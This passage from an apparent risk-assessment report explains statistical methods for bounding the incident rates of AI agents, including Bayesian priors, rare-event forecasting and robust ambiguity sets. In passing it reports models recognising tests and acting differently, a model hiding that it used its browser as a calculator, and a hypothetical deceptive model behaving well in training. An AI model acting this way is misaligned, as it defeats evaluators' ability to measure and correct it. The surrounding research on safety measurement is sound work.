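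The worst case is the q that gives the highest expected failure probability. A high q adds little, because the clean record makes it very unlikely: a system that failed 1% of the time would have about a 0.004% chance of 1,000 clean trials. A system with a q of one in a million would almost certainly have a clean record, but such a small q also adds almost nothing. The worst q is about 0.001, which gives the system roughly a 35% chance of a clean record and makes the expected failure probability about 0.00004. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), which applies the method to catastrophic failures of underwater robots, cites a proof that no other prior consistent with the statement gives a higher expected failure probability.

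The flat prior gave about 0.001, 25 times higher than the conservative method's figure. Despite its name, the conservative method is more favourable here because this assessor began 90% sure that failure is impossible, while the flat prior gives that possibility no weight. The result depends heavily on that 90%, as changing it shows.

| Prior confidence that failure is impossible | Worst-case expected failure probability after 1,000 clean trials |
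|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.00028 |
| 90% | 0.00004 |
| 99% | 0.000004 |

The method does not help an assessor who has no such confidence, because the worst prior could then put all its weight on a failure probability just below one. The trials cannot confirm the 90% either, because the remaining 10% might lie at a failure probability so small that 1,000 clean trials were almost certain anyway. The assessor would then still be only 90% confident.

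The 90% therefore has to come from another source. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest two ways to estimate such a figure for aircraft software, where the most critical programs must meet 71 assurance objectives. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives target. The other is to count comparable systems that have been in service without such failures. They acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches, and they propose experiments rather than report results.

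An AI agent has no comparable history of certified predecessors, and nobody can yet prove that the design of a large machine-learning system is correct. The firm also cannot claim that incidents are impossible, because its agents have already caused one.

### Evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars raise the same difficulty, since they rely on machine learning and some have had fatal crashes. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace "failure is impossible" with a weaker claim, that the car meets an engineering goal. The goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The assessor states only how confident they are, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal.

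A RAND Corporation study used the classical limit to calculate how many miles without a fatality would justify 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. The result is 3.0 divided by the human fatality rate per mile, or 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are enough given 90% prior confidence that the car is that safe, but that 476 million are needed given 10% prior confidence.

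The gap comes from the assessor's starting odds. Confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is 19 to 1, so an assessor who starts at 90% needs the test only to roughly double the odds. The worst prior puts the assessor's doubt on a car slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Such a car would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality, which is just low enough for a fatality-free test to raise the odds that much. An assessor who starts at 10% needs the test to multiply the odds by 171. "95% confidence" also means something different here from what it means in the RAND calculation, so the three mileages are not quite comparable.

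Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the car when something goes wrong and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that how to justify such strong beliefs still needs investigation.

When they wrote, Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles. Mileage has since grown, with estimates by Mengesha and colleagues for automated vehicles in the United States totaling 244 million miles for 2024 and 2025. Even if none of those miles had involved a fatality, the classical upper limit on the fatality rate would be about 1.23 per 100 million miles, still slightly above the human rate. One fatality would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The total also combines different companies and software versions, so it could not establish the safety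 of any one car.

The overall crash rate is much easier to measure. If crashes are independent, chance variation in the 1,021 reported in 2025 adds an error of only about 6% either way. The mileage estimate is probably more uncertain than that.

### A worst case for one question only

A prior that is worst for one question can be too optimistic for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors may miss this. In the 1,000-trial example, the expected failure probability was highest when the 10% doubt was placed at about 0.001. But confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 0.0005 is lowest when the doubt is placed just above 0.0005, because a system with that failure probability exceeds the limit and is also likely to survive the trials. That prior gives 94% confidence. Reusing the earlier prior would overstate it at 96%.

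The same mistake occurs in the other direction too. With the doubt at 0.0005, the expected failure probability is calculated as 0.00003 instead of 0.00004. These errors are small, but they always make the system look safer than it is in the true worst case.

The firm cares about expected annual cost. It assumes that every incident costs $2 million, so the expected cost under each option depends only on the expected incident rate. A prior chosen to give the lowest confidence that the rate is below some limit would therefore be the wrong one to use.

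### What one failure does to the worst case

Conservative inference is fairly simple when no failures have been observed, but a single failure can make its result useless unless the assessor can specify more about the prior.

Suppose the firm had been 80% confident, before its first year, that its baseline rate was at most one incident a year. The worst prior puts that 80% at rates close to zero, where an incident in the first year would have been almost impossible. Since an incident did happen, nearly all the probability moves to the other 20%, which the prior can put at any rate above one, so the worst-case expected rate has no upper limit.

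The firm can fix this by stating a floor, a rate that it is sure the true rate is not below. The worst-case expected rate is about 1.2 incidents a year with a floor of one incident in ten years, 2.6 with a floor of one in 100 years, and 4.7 with a floor of one in 1,000 years. Allowing for a safer agent raises the worst-case expected rate because the safer the agent might have been, the more surprising the incident is.

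*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general version of this problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and assigns a probability to each. The method finds the smallest chance that the next m uses of the software will all succeed. If any failure has occurred, the assessor needs at least three intervals. With fewer, the worst-case chance of future success is zero no matter how many other uses have succeeded.

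In one of their examples, a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed requires 4,602 uses without a failure under a flat prior. They then keep only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three intervals and search for the worst prior that matches them. This raises the requirement to about 39,000 to 47,000 uses, depending on where the intervals begin and end. If there has been one failure, the requirement is 9,229 uses under the flat prior and about 52,000 to 63,000 under the worst priors. The roughly tenfold gap when there are no failures comes entirely from details of the flat prior that the assessor may have had no reason to believe.

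After an operator fixes a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference than to start a new record at zero, according to a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that Salako and Muhammad cite. The operator would need good evidence that the fix worked before dropping the incident from the count.

The kind of failure also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad compare records that distinguish these two kinds of failure with records that only count failures.

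Accounting for the type of failure makes no difference when the record is clean, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. In one of the paper's cases, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. Regaining 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions if the analysis accounts for the type of failure, roughly 1,000 times as many as if it ignores it. For this result to hold, the assessor must set a minimum probability for each type of failure. Without those minimums, the worst-case prior can rule out a good monitor ever failing in the way this one did. The failure then proves that the monitor is bad, and no number of further correct decisions restores confidence.

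No firm could run tests on anything near the scale of that example, but its lesson also applies to smaller records. If an agent can either delete data or leak it, an entry marked only "serious harm" doesn't show which happened, and the analyst may need that information. An estimate from such an entry can be too optimistic even when the analyst uses a method designed to be conservative.

### Incidents that come in clusters

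All the limits so far depend on independence, and the upper limit is too low if one fault can harm several clients.

Suppose faults arrive independently and each causes two incidents on average. Half cause one incident, a quarter cause two, an eighth cause three, and so on. The firm's single incident would then give an upper limit of about 8.2 incidents a year instead of 4.74. At that limit, with the safeguard factors at their best estimates, suspension would become the cheapest option.

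Doubt about whether uses fail independently also changes what an assessor can conclude from a clean record. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which a failure can make the next use more likely to fail. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, worst-case confidence in the 1-in-10,000 bound rises at first and then falls.

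A long run with no observed failures may mean that the software is reliable. It may also mean that failures come in long bursts that have not started yet, that the tests were too easy, or that nobody noticed the failures. As the run grows longer, the worst prior puts more and more weight on these other explanations.

If the assessor thinks the software might have no faults, worst-case confidence levels off instead of falling as tests accumulate. Salako and Zhao's formula implies that it never exceeds about 87.5% for an assessor who is 70% confident that the software has no faults and assigns a 10% probability to failures that cluster. More tests of the same kind would not raise that limit, so the assessor would need different evidence, such as a check that the tests resemble real use.

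In a similar analysis, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that results with and without the assumption of independence stay close for longer when the assessor has little doubt about independence and strong prior confidence in the system. An operator can therefore calculate the limit both ways and see whether the difference affects its decision.

### Changing conditions and changing systems

The incident rate stays constant only if the work stays much the same. The firm measures exposure by volume, so it assumes that twice as many tasks bring twice as many incidents. If new clients give its agents broader permissions, the rate per task may rise and the first year's limits would no longer apply.

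In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) partly defend the assumption of a constant incident rate for cars whose software keeps changing. If a separate safety system prevents most accidents and stays the same, the overall rate may be roughly constant even as the driving software changes. Fixed limits on what an agent can delete might have the same effect. The rate would still be only approximately constant, because new software can fail in new ways that the safety system handles less well.

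Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Disengagements are a common measure of improvement because they happen more often than incidents. But drivers sometimes take over without good reason and sometimes miss real dangers, and they may become less alert as the car improves. Even a reliable downward trend would not show that the latest update was safe. If that update made the car much more dangerous, a forecast based on the trend would stay the same until the next failure.

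When the system changes, the old record still has some value, but only if the assessor has reason to think the new version is no worse. In the 2020 study, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, B needs another 19 million miles. At 80% certainty, B needs about 170 million, which is more than version A needed.

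The assessor began with 90% confidence that A met its engineering goal, but for B they believe only that it is probably no worse than A. This difference explains the last figure, which looks paradoxical because the assessor seems to have more evidence about B than they once had about A.

AI agents can change several times a year. Suppose the firm switched to a new model halfway through its first year, and the incident happened before the switch. The current version then has half a unit of exposure and no incidents. From that record alone, the upper limit on its incident rate is 3.0 ÷ 0.5, or six incidents a year. That is higher than the full-year limit of 4.74, even though the full-year record includes an incident.

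## Adding test results and expert estimates

The firm's record puts its baseline rate between 0.05 and 4.74 incidents a year. At 4.74, with the safeguard factors at their best estimates, human approval costs $3.4 million a year, suspension $4.0 million, the monitor $5.2 million and doing nothing $9.5 million, so the worst-case rule picks human approval. Narrowing the range would change that choice only if the upper limit fell below about 1.7, where the monitor becomes cheaper. The firm could wait for more years of data, or it could test its agents and ask experts. (Tests of a safeguard bear on the safeguard factor instead.)

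Ordinary testing is slow. If the agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, a rate of 1.7 incidents a year is about one in 60,000 tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher would take about 180,000 test tasks without an incident. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from much smaller samples.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test normally records whether each answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses once may still produce it one time in 10,000. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises.

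The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The method assumes that, among high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score decreases linearly with that score. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the worst in 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and the line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%.

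Researchers tested the extreme-value method on queries that a language model wrote to seek instructions for 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also understated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

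An operator is usually more interested in the chance that at least one of many queries leads to harm. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of a factor of about 20. Such a forecast is too imprecise to help the firm, whose record already puts the upper limit at less than five times its best estimate, but it could help an operator that has no record yet.

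These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording one query raised the Phi-4 model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A language model did the rewording, with no attempt to trick Phi-4. A test on a single wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in real use, although estimates over many queries and wordings did predict the risk on unseen ones from the same pool.

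Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in, because sampling thousands of answers to each query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a firm that rents its model from a developer usually lacks.

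### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, works on even smaller probabilities. Its paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often random inputs make a model output a particular token, or word fragment. The models had one, two or four layers, which is tiny by current standards. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method then had 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

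One study compared two ways to estimate the probability that a model outputs a particular token. Importance sampling searched for inputs that trigger the token. Activation extrapolation fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and estimated the probability from its tail. One version of extrapolation split each internal state into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them in every possible pair, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both methods outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two.

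The Alignment Research Center hopes for methods that can estimate risk without finding an input that causes a catastrophe. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that a deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspects it is in training, so a search could fail to find any failure. Analysis of the model's internals might still reveal the risk. In the center's illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1%, which gives a probability of 10^(−40) if the features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

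In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) later found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their method, which approaches the rare event in stages, usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better. The heavier penalty fits an operator setting an upper limit for a worst-case rule, since an underestimate could leave the operator with too little protection.

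In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities without running any inputs through the network. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, and its typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. But it has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and trained networks remain an open problem.

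Other methods already work on full-size models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs no access to a model's internals, which they tested on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries. They measured excessively long answers to artificial prompts and warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, so the firm could not put those probabilities into its cost formula.

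### Splitting an incident into steps

Another approach is to describe how an incident would unfold and estimate each step separately. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend this combination of scenarios and estimates, which is routine in nuclear power and aviation. Engineers may use an event tree, which works forward from a first event to its possible consequences, or a fault tree, which works back from the harm to the failures that could cause it. For the firm, a simple chain with illustrative numbers might look like this:

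| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attempts a destructive change that nobody requested | 1 in 100 tasks | 1 in 300 to 3 in 100 |
| Its permissions allow the change | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |
| The data are valuable enough for a $2 million loss | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |
| Nobody stops or reverses the change in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 |

Multiplying the best estimates by 100,000 tasks gives one incident a year. But each step is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, so the product is uncertain by a factor of up to

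3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

The rate could be anywhere from 0.012 to 81 incidents a year, and each of the firm's four options is cheapest somewhere in that range.

The factor reaches 81 only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is 9 under the standard assumption that each estimate's logarithm follows a bell curve. The firm would need a reason to use 9, because someone who is too optimistic about the agents at one step may well be too optimistic at the others.

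The steps may also be linked, so each probability has to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If careless managers set loose permissions and also fail to watch the agents, a change that gets past the permissions is less likely to be stopped. In the extreme case where nobody ever stops such a change, the rate rises from one incident a year to ten. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends not to account for such dependence.

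Data on some of the steps can narrow the range considerably. The first three steps describe an event that will cause serious harm unless someone intervenes. If the firm had one incident and seven near misses of this kind, it saw eight such events. The method that gave 0.05 to 4.74 incidents a year then gives 4.0 to 14.4 events a year. Multiplying by the range for the last step gives 0.13 to 4.3 incidents a year, provided that staff noticed every near miss. To bring the upper limit below 1.7, the firm would have to show that no more than about 12% of these events cause serious harm, which it could test by running drills.

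### Asking a panel of experts

Experts can supply estimates for steps that have no data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI of different skill levels would change these quantities. They gave a confidence interval with each estimate, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again.

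This is a version of the Delphi method, which collects estimates in rounds. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then states how confident they are that the range contains the true value. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

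The nine experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities. The spread also widened as the AI's assumed skill increased, and the experts differed greatly in how sure they were. Part of the apparent agreement on probabilities may come from the scale, which runs only from 0 to 1. Estimates of 0.1% and 3% look close on that scale, but the firm's incident rate would be 30 times higher with the second than with the first. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

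They also used language models to simulate the expert panel. The simulated panel's probability estimates were close to the human panel's, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, and its estimates were less uncertain overall. An ambiguity set built from such a panel could easily be too small. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

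The choice of safeguard can depend on how an operator combines expert estimates as well as how it collects them. Murray and colleagues pool their experts into a single distribution, whereas a worst-case rule can keep each expert's estimate separate. Suppose eight experts put the firm's rate at 0.5 incidents a year and a ninth puts it at ten. The average is about 1.6, which favours the monitor, but the worst case is ten, which favours suspension. The firm can reasonably exclude the ninth estimate, because at ten incidents a year there would have been only a 0.05% chance of its first-year record of at most one incident.

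### The gap between tests and use

The best evidence on how well tests predict models' behaviour in real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the final reply and had a new model write its own. They then compared how often the new model misbehaved in these replies with how often it misbehaved after release. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones.

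The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was about as accurate overall as the simulation, although the simulation did better where rates had changed substantially. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so these error factors may not hold for anything as rare as a serious incident.

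Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Agents' environments are harder to reproduce because the files and tools they depend on may have changed since the original task. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When it had access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool use, another model could hardly tell real runs from simulated ones.

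Models can also recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This does not prove that a model behaves differently when tested. But in tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning included references to being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. These references seemed to affect its decisions more often in the tests than in simulated deployments.

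### Adding a constraint to the ambiguity set

To use a test result or an expert estimate, the operator turns it into a range for the baseline rate:

estimate ÷ k ≤ baseline rate ≤ estimate × k

Here k is the largest factor by which the estimate could plausibly be wrong. It should be based on how far off similar forecasts have been, because a test's statistical error covers only chance variation within the test. The ambiguity set then contains only the rates that satisfy both this constraint and the limits from the incident record. An expert who will say only "I am 90% sure that the rate is below two" can still contribute a constraint in the form of a partial prior.

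Suppose the firm estimates its rate at 0.4 incidents a year from a simulated deployment combined with checks on the later steps. The errors OpenAI found give some idea of what k might be.

| k | Upper limit from the test | Upper limit after adding the record | Choice under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Monitor, at $1.3 million |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Human approval, at $2.3 million |
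| 21 | 8.4 | 4.74 | Human approval, at $3.4 million |

The test changes the firm's choice only if k is below about 4. If the firm uses the smaller of two limits, and each has a 5% chance of being too low, the smaller one has up to a 10% chance of being too low. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the firm can use 97.5% limits for both, which raises the limit based on the record to 5.57.

The firm should leave some evidence out of the set. If a model probably behaved better because it recognised the test, the firm should discard the upper limit, though any harm the model did in the test still supports a lower limit. If testers chose prompts to provoke failures, the test probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, so the firm should discard the lower limit but can keep the upper one. A test of an old model, or of one with narrower permissions, may not apply at all.

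Another warning sign is a test result that conflicts with the incident record. If a test gave a range of 0.001 to 0.02 incidents a year, the firm's first-year incident would have had at most a 2% chance of happening. The firm should then check whether the test could have reproduced that incident, and drop the constraint if it could not. It should also leave out any estimate if it has no basis for choosing k. Leaving out a constraint widens the set and may lead the firm to overspend on safeguards, but a constraint that is too tight could exclude the true rate.

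## Choosing the ambiguity set and its size

The firm's range of 0.05 to 4.74 incidents a year already defines an ambiguity set, which contains every Poisson distribution with a rate in that range. Other families of ambiguity set are designed for operators who are also unsure how much an incident would cost, or who doubt that next year will resemble their record. With few or no incidents on record, the families differ most in how they treat a severe event that has never happened. Some give it zero probability, however large the operator makes the set. In others, its effect depends on figures that the operator must supply, such as the largest possible loss.

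The calculations in this section fix each safeguard factor at its best estimate, because ambiguity sets that depend on the chosen option need to be treated separately.

### Rate intervals and moment sets

With a rate interval, the worst case is always the upper limit, so the worst-case cost is positive even when no incidents have been recorded. One year without incidents gives an upper limit of three a year, so the worst-case cost is $6.0 million for doing nothing, $3.5 million for the monitor, $2.7 million for human approval and $4.0 million for suspension. The weakness of this method is that it allows for uncertainty about how often incidents happen but assumes that each one costs $2 million.

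Expected cost depends only on the average number of incidents, so a Poisson distribution gives the same answer as any other distribution with the same average. A moment set contains every distribution that meets given limits on summaries such as the mean and variance. The set of all distributions with the same average is one example. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some textbook inequalities give the worst case over a moment set. For example, if the average annual loss is $2 million, Markov's inequality caps the chance of losing $100 million or more in a year at 2%. The worst distribution has a 2% chance of losing exactly $100 million and a 98% chance of losing nothing.

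Fixing the variance as well narrows the set, but very different distributions remain in it. A Poisson distribution with a rate of one also has a variance of one, and it gives a 0.37% chance of five or more incidents in a year. Another distribution with the same mean and variance gives a 20% chance of no incidents, a 75% chance of one and a 5% chance of five. The two have the same expected cost, but the second is much more dangerous for a firm that five incidents would bankrupt.

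A moment set built only from a record with no incidents is useless, because the observed mean and variance are both zero and the only distribution that matches them has no incidents. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version by Delage and Ye (2010) that allows for errors in both figures, but its limits are multiples of the observed variance, so they are also zero. The operator has to take the limits from another source, such as the exact upper limit on the rate.

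### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Many ambiguity sets are balls, which contain every distribution within a given radius of the nominal distribution P̂. One common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P̂) = sum over all outcomes z of Q(z) × ln[Q(z) ÷ P̂(z)]

The divergence is zero when Q and P̂ are the same, and it grows as Q gives more probability to outcomes that are rare under P̂. If Q gives any probability to an outcome that has none under P̂, the divergence is infinite.

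Suppose an agent completes n tasks without an incident, and the operator uses the observed frequencies as the nominal distribution P̂. Incidents then have zero probability under P̂, so KL(Q‖P̂) is infinite for every Q that gives them positive probability. The ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r therefore contains only P̂, and the worst-case expected loss is zero for any finite radius r.

The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping P̂ and Q gives a very different set. KL(P̂‖Q) weights each outcome by its probability under P̂, so with a clean record only one term remains, the one for a task without an incident. If each task has a probability p of causing an incident under Q, then

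KL(P̂‖Q) = 1 × ln[1 ÷ (1 − p)] = −ln(1 − p)

Keeping this at or below r means p can be at most 1 − e^(−r). With r = ln(20) ÷ n, the largest p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so it equals the 95% upper limit for n clean trials. For 1,000 clean tasks, the radius r is about 0.003 and the upper limit on p is about 0.3%.

Kuhn and colleagues call this second kind of ball a likelihood ambiguity set, because it contains the distributions under which the observed record has at least a chosen likelihood. They cite a 2021 proof that, for a fixed radius r and a large number of observations n, this set gives the least conservative limit on expected loss whose chance of error falls as e^(−rn). Setting e^(−rn) to 5% gives the radius of ln(20) ÷ n.

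This radius no longer gives the exact limit once the record contains an incident. If the firm's agents carry out 100,000 tasks in a year with one incident, the radius gives an upper limit of about 5.7 incidents a year, while the exact limit is 4.74. A common large-sample rule sets the radius at about 1.35 ÷ n, which is too small when the record contains no incidents. After a year without incidents, it gives an upper limit of 1.35 a year, although a firm with that true rate would have a 26% chance of such a year. An operator with so few incidents can avoid both errors by calculating the exact limit.

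A likelihood set also needs a limit on how large a loss can be. After 1,000 tasks without an incident, the worst-case expected loss per task is 0.3% of the largest loss the operator considers possible. That is about $6,000 if the largest loss is $2 million, and about $600,000 if it is $200 million. The ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r needs no such limit, but only because it excludes losses that have never happened. The firm's record contains one loss of $2 million, so distributions in this ball can give a $2 million loss a higher probability, but none can include a loss of $50 million.

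### How Wasserstein balls reach unseen events

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one into the other, where each move counts as the probability moved times how far it moves. Moving a 10% chance from zero incidents a year to five, for example, adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 incidents a year. The distance stays finite even when probability moves to an outcome that has never happened, so a Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give unseen events some probability.

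The worst-case expected loss has a simple form. Suppose that the loss rises by at most L for each extra incident. Moving a share s of the probability over a distance d then raises the expected loss by at most L × s × d. Within a ball of radius ε, the values of s × d for all the moves add up to at most ε, so the expected loss rises by at most L × ε. If the loss can keep rising at its steepest slope without limit, some distribution in the ball reaches or comes arbitrarily close to that bound, and

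worst-case expected loss = nominal expected loss + radius × slope

Guo (2026) proves this in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* for losses made up of straight-line pieces when outcomes can take any value. The firm cannot have fewer than zero incidents, but the formula still holds because the firm's loss rises in a straight line with no upper limit. The formula would fail if a contract capped the firm's liability at $4 million a year. With a nominal distribution of exactly one incident a year and a radius of 3.74, it would give $9.5 million for doing nothing, but the worst case could not exceed $4 million.

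Without the cap, each extra incident costs the firm $2 million if it does nothing, $1 million with the monitor, $0.4 million with human approval and nothing with suspension. These slopes determine how quickly each option's worst-case cost rises with the radius.

| Radius (incidents a year) | Nothing more ($ million) | Monitor ($ million) | Human approval ($ million) | Suspension ($ million) | Choice |
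|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | Monitor |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | Monitor |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | Human approval |
| 3.74 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | Human approval |
| 6 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | Suspension |

A radius of 3.74 gives the same costs as the rate interval, because it allows the average to rise from 1 to 4.74. After a year with no incidents, the nominal average is zero, so the worst-case rate equals the radius. The ball therefore allows for unseen incidents, but the incident-free record gives no basis for choosing the radius.

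Wasserstein balls can make remote events far more likely than under the nominal distribution. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, study a version of the ball based on squared distances. The worst-case probability of a rare event then equals the nominal probability of a larger event that includes every outcome within a certain distance of the original one. If a quantity follows a bell curve, the chance that it is at least five standard deviations above the mean is about 3 in 10 million. A radius of only 0.1 standard deviations raises the worst-case probability to about 0.27%, some 9,000 times higher.

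The gap widens for more extreme events. At ten standard deviations, the nominal probability is less than 1 in 10^23, but the worst-case probability is still at least 1 in 10,000. Ahn and colleagues prove that as an event moves further out, its worst-case probability falls no faster than the inverse square of the distance, while its nominal probability falls exponentially. An increase this large is reasonable if the operator has little reason to trust the tail of the bell curve, but excessive if it has good data on the tail.

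### Contamination sets and loss ceilings

An operator may trust its record for most cases but suspect that it does not apply to a few. A contamination set, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, contains every mixture of the form

Q = (1 − ε) × P̂ + ε × R

where R can be any distribution at all. One interpretation of ε is the probability that the source of information is unreliable. The worst R always produces the largest possible loss, so

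worst-case expected loss = (1 − ε) × nominal expected loss + ε × largest possible loss

Take the firm's nominal loss of $2 million a year with no added safeguard, and suppose that 2% of outcomes are arbitrary. If the largest possible loss is $200 million, the worst-case expected loss is

0.98 × $2 million + 0.02 × $200 million = $5.96 million

If the largest possible loss is $1 billion, the same calculation gives $21.96 million. The nominal loss contributes $1.96 million to both figures, so the firm's record has little influence on either. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite.

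The ceiling also changes which option is cheapest. Suppose that each safeguard stops the same fraction of extreme losses as of ordinary ones. With a $200 million ceiling, the worst-case cost is $2.7 million for human approval, $3.5 million for the monitor and $4.0 million for suspension. Suspension becomes cheapest when the ceiling rises above about $530 million, and with a $1 billion ceiling the worst-case cost of human approval is $5.9 million.

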